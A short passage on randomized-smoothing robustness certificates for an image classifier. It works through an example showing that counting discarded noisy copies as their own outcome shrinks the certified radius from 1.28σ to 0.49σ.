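which is above one half and seems to certify "cat". But the formula applies to shares of all the copies, and the attack can also change which copies the network discards. In the worst case, the "cat" copies lie at one end of the noise cloud, the "dog" copies at the other, and the discarded ones in between. Moving the cloud towards the "dog" end could reduce the share of "cat" from 9% to 1% and raise the share of "dog" from 1% to 9%. The retained vote would then be about nine to one for "dog".

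A valid certificate has to treat "discarded" as an outcome of its own. The label is safe as long as the lower bound on the share of "cat" stays above the upper bound on the share of "dog", which here holds for perturbations up to

σ · (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) / 2 = 0.49σ.

Calculating from the retained votes alone would have given 1.28σ, more than two and a half times as much. A stricter classifier could require a majority of all the copies, and would then abstain on this image.
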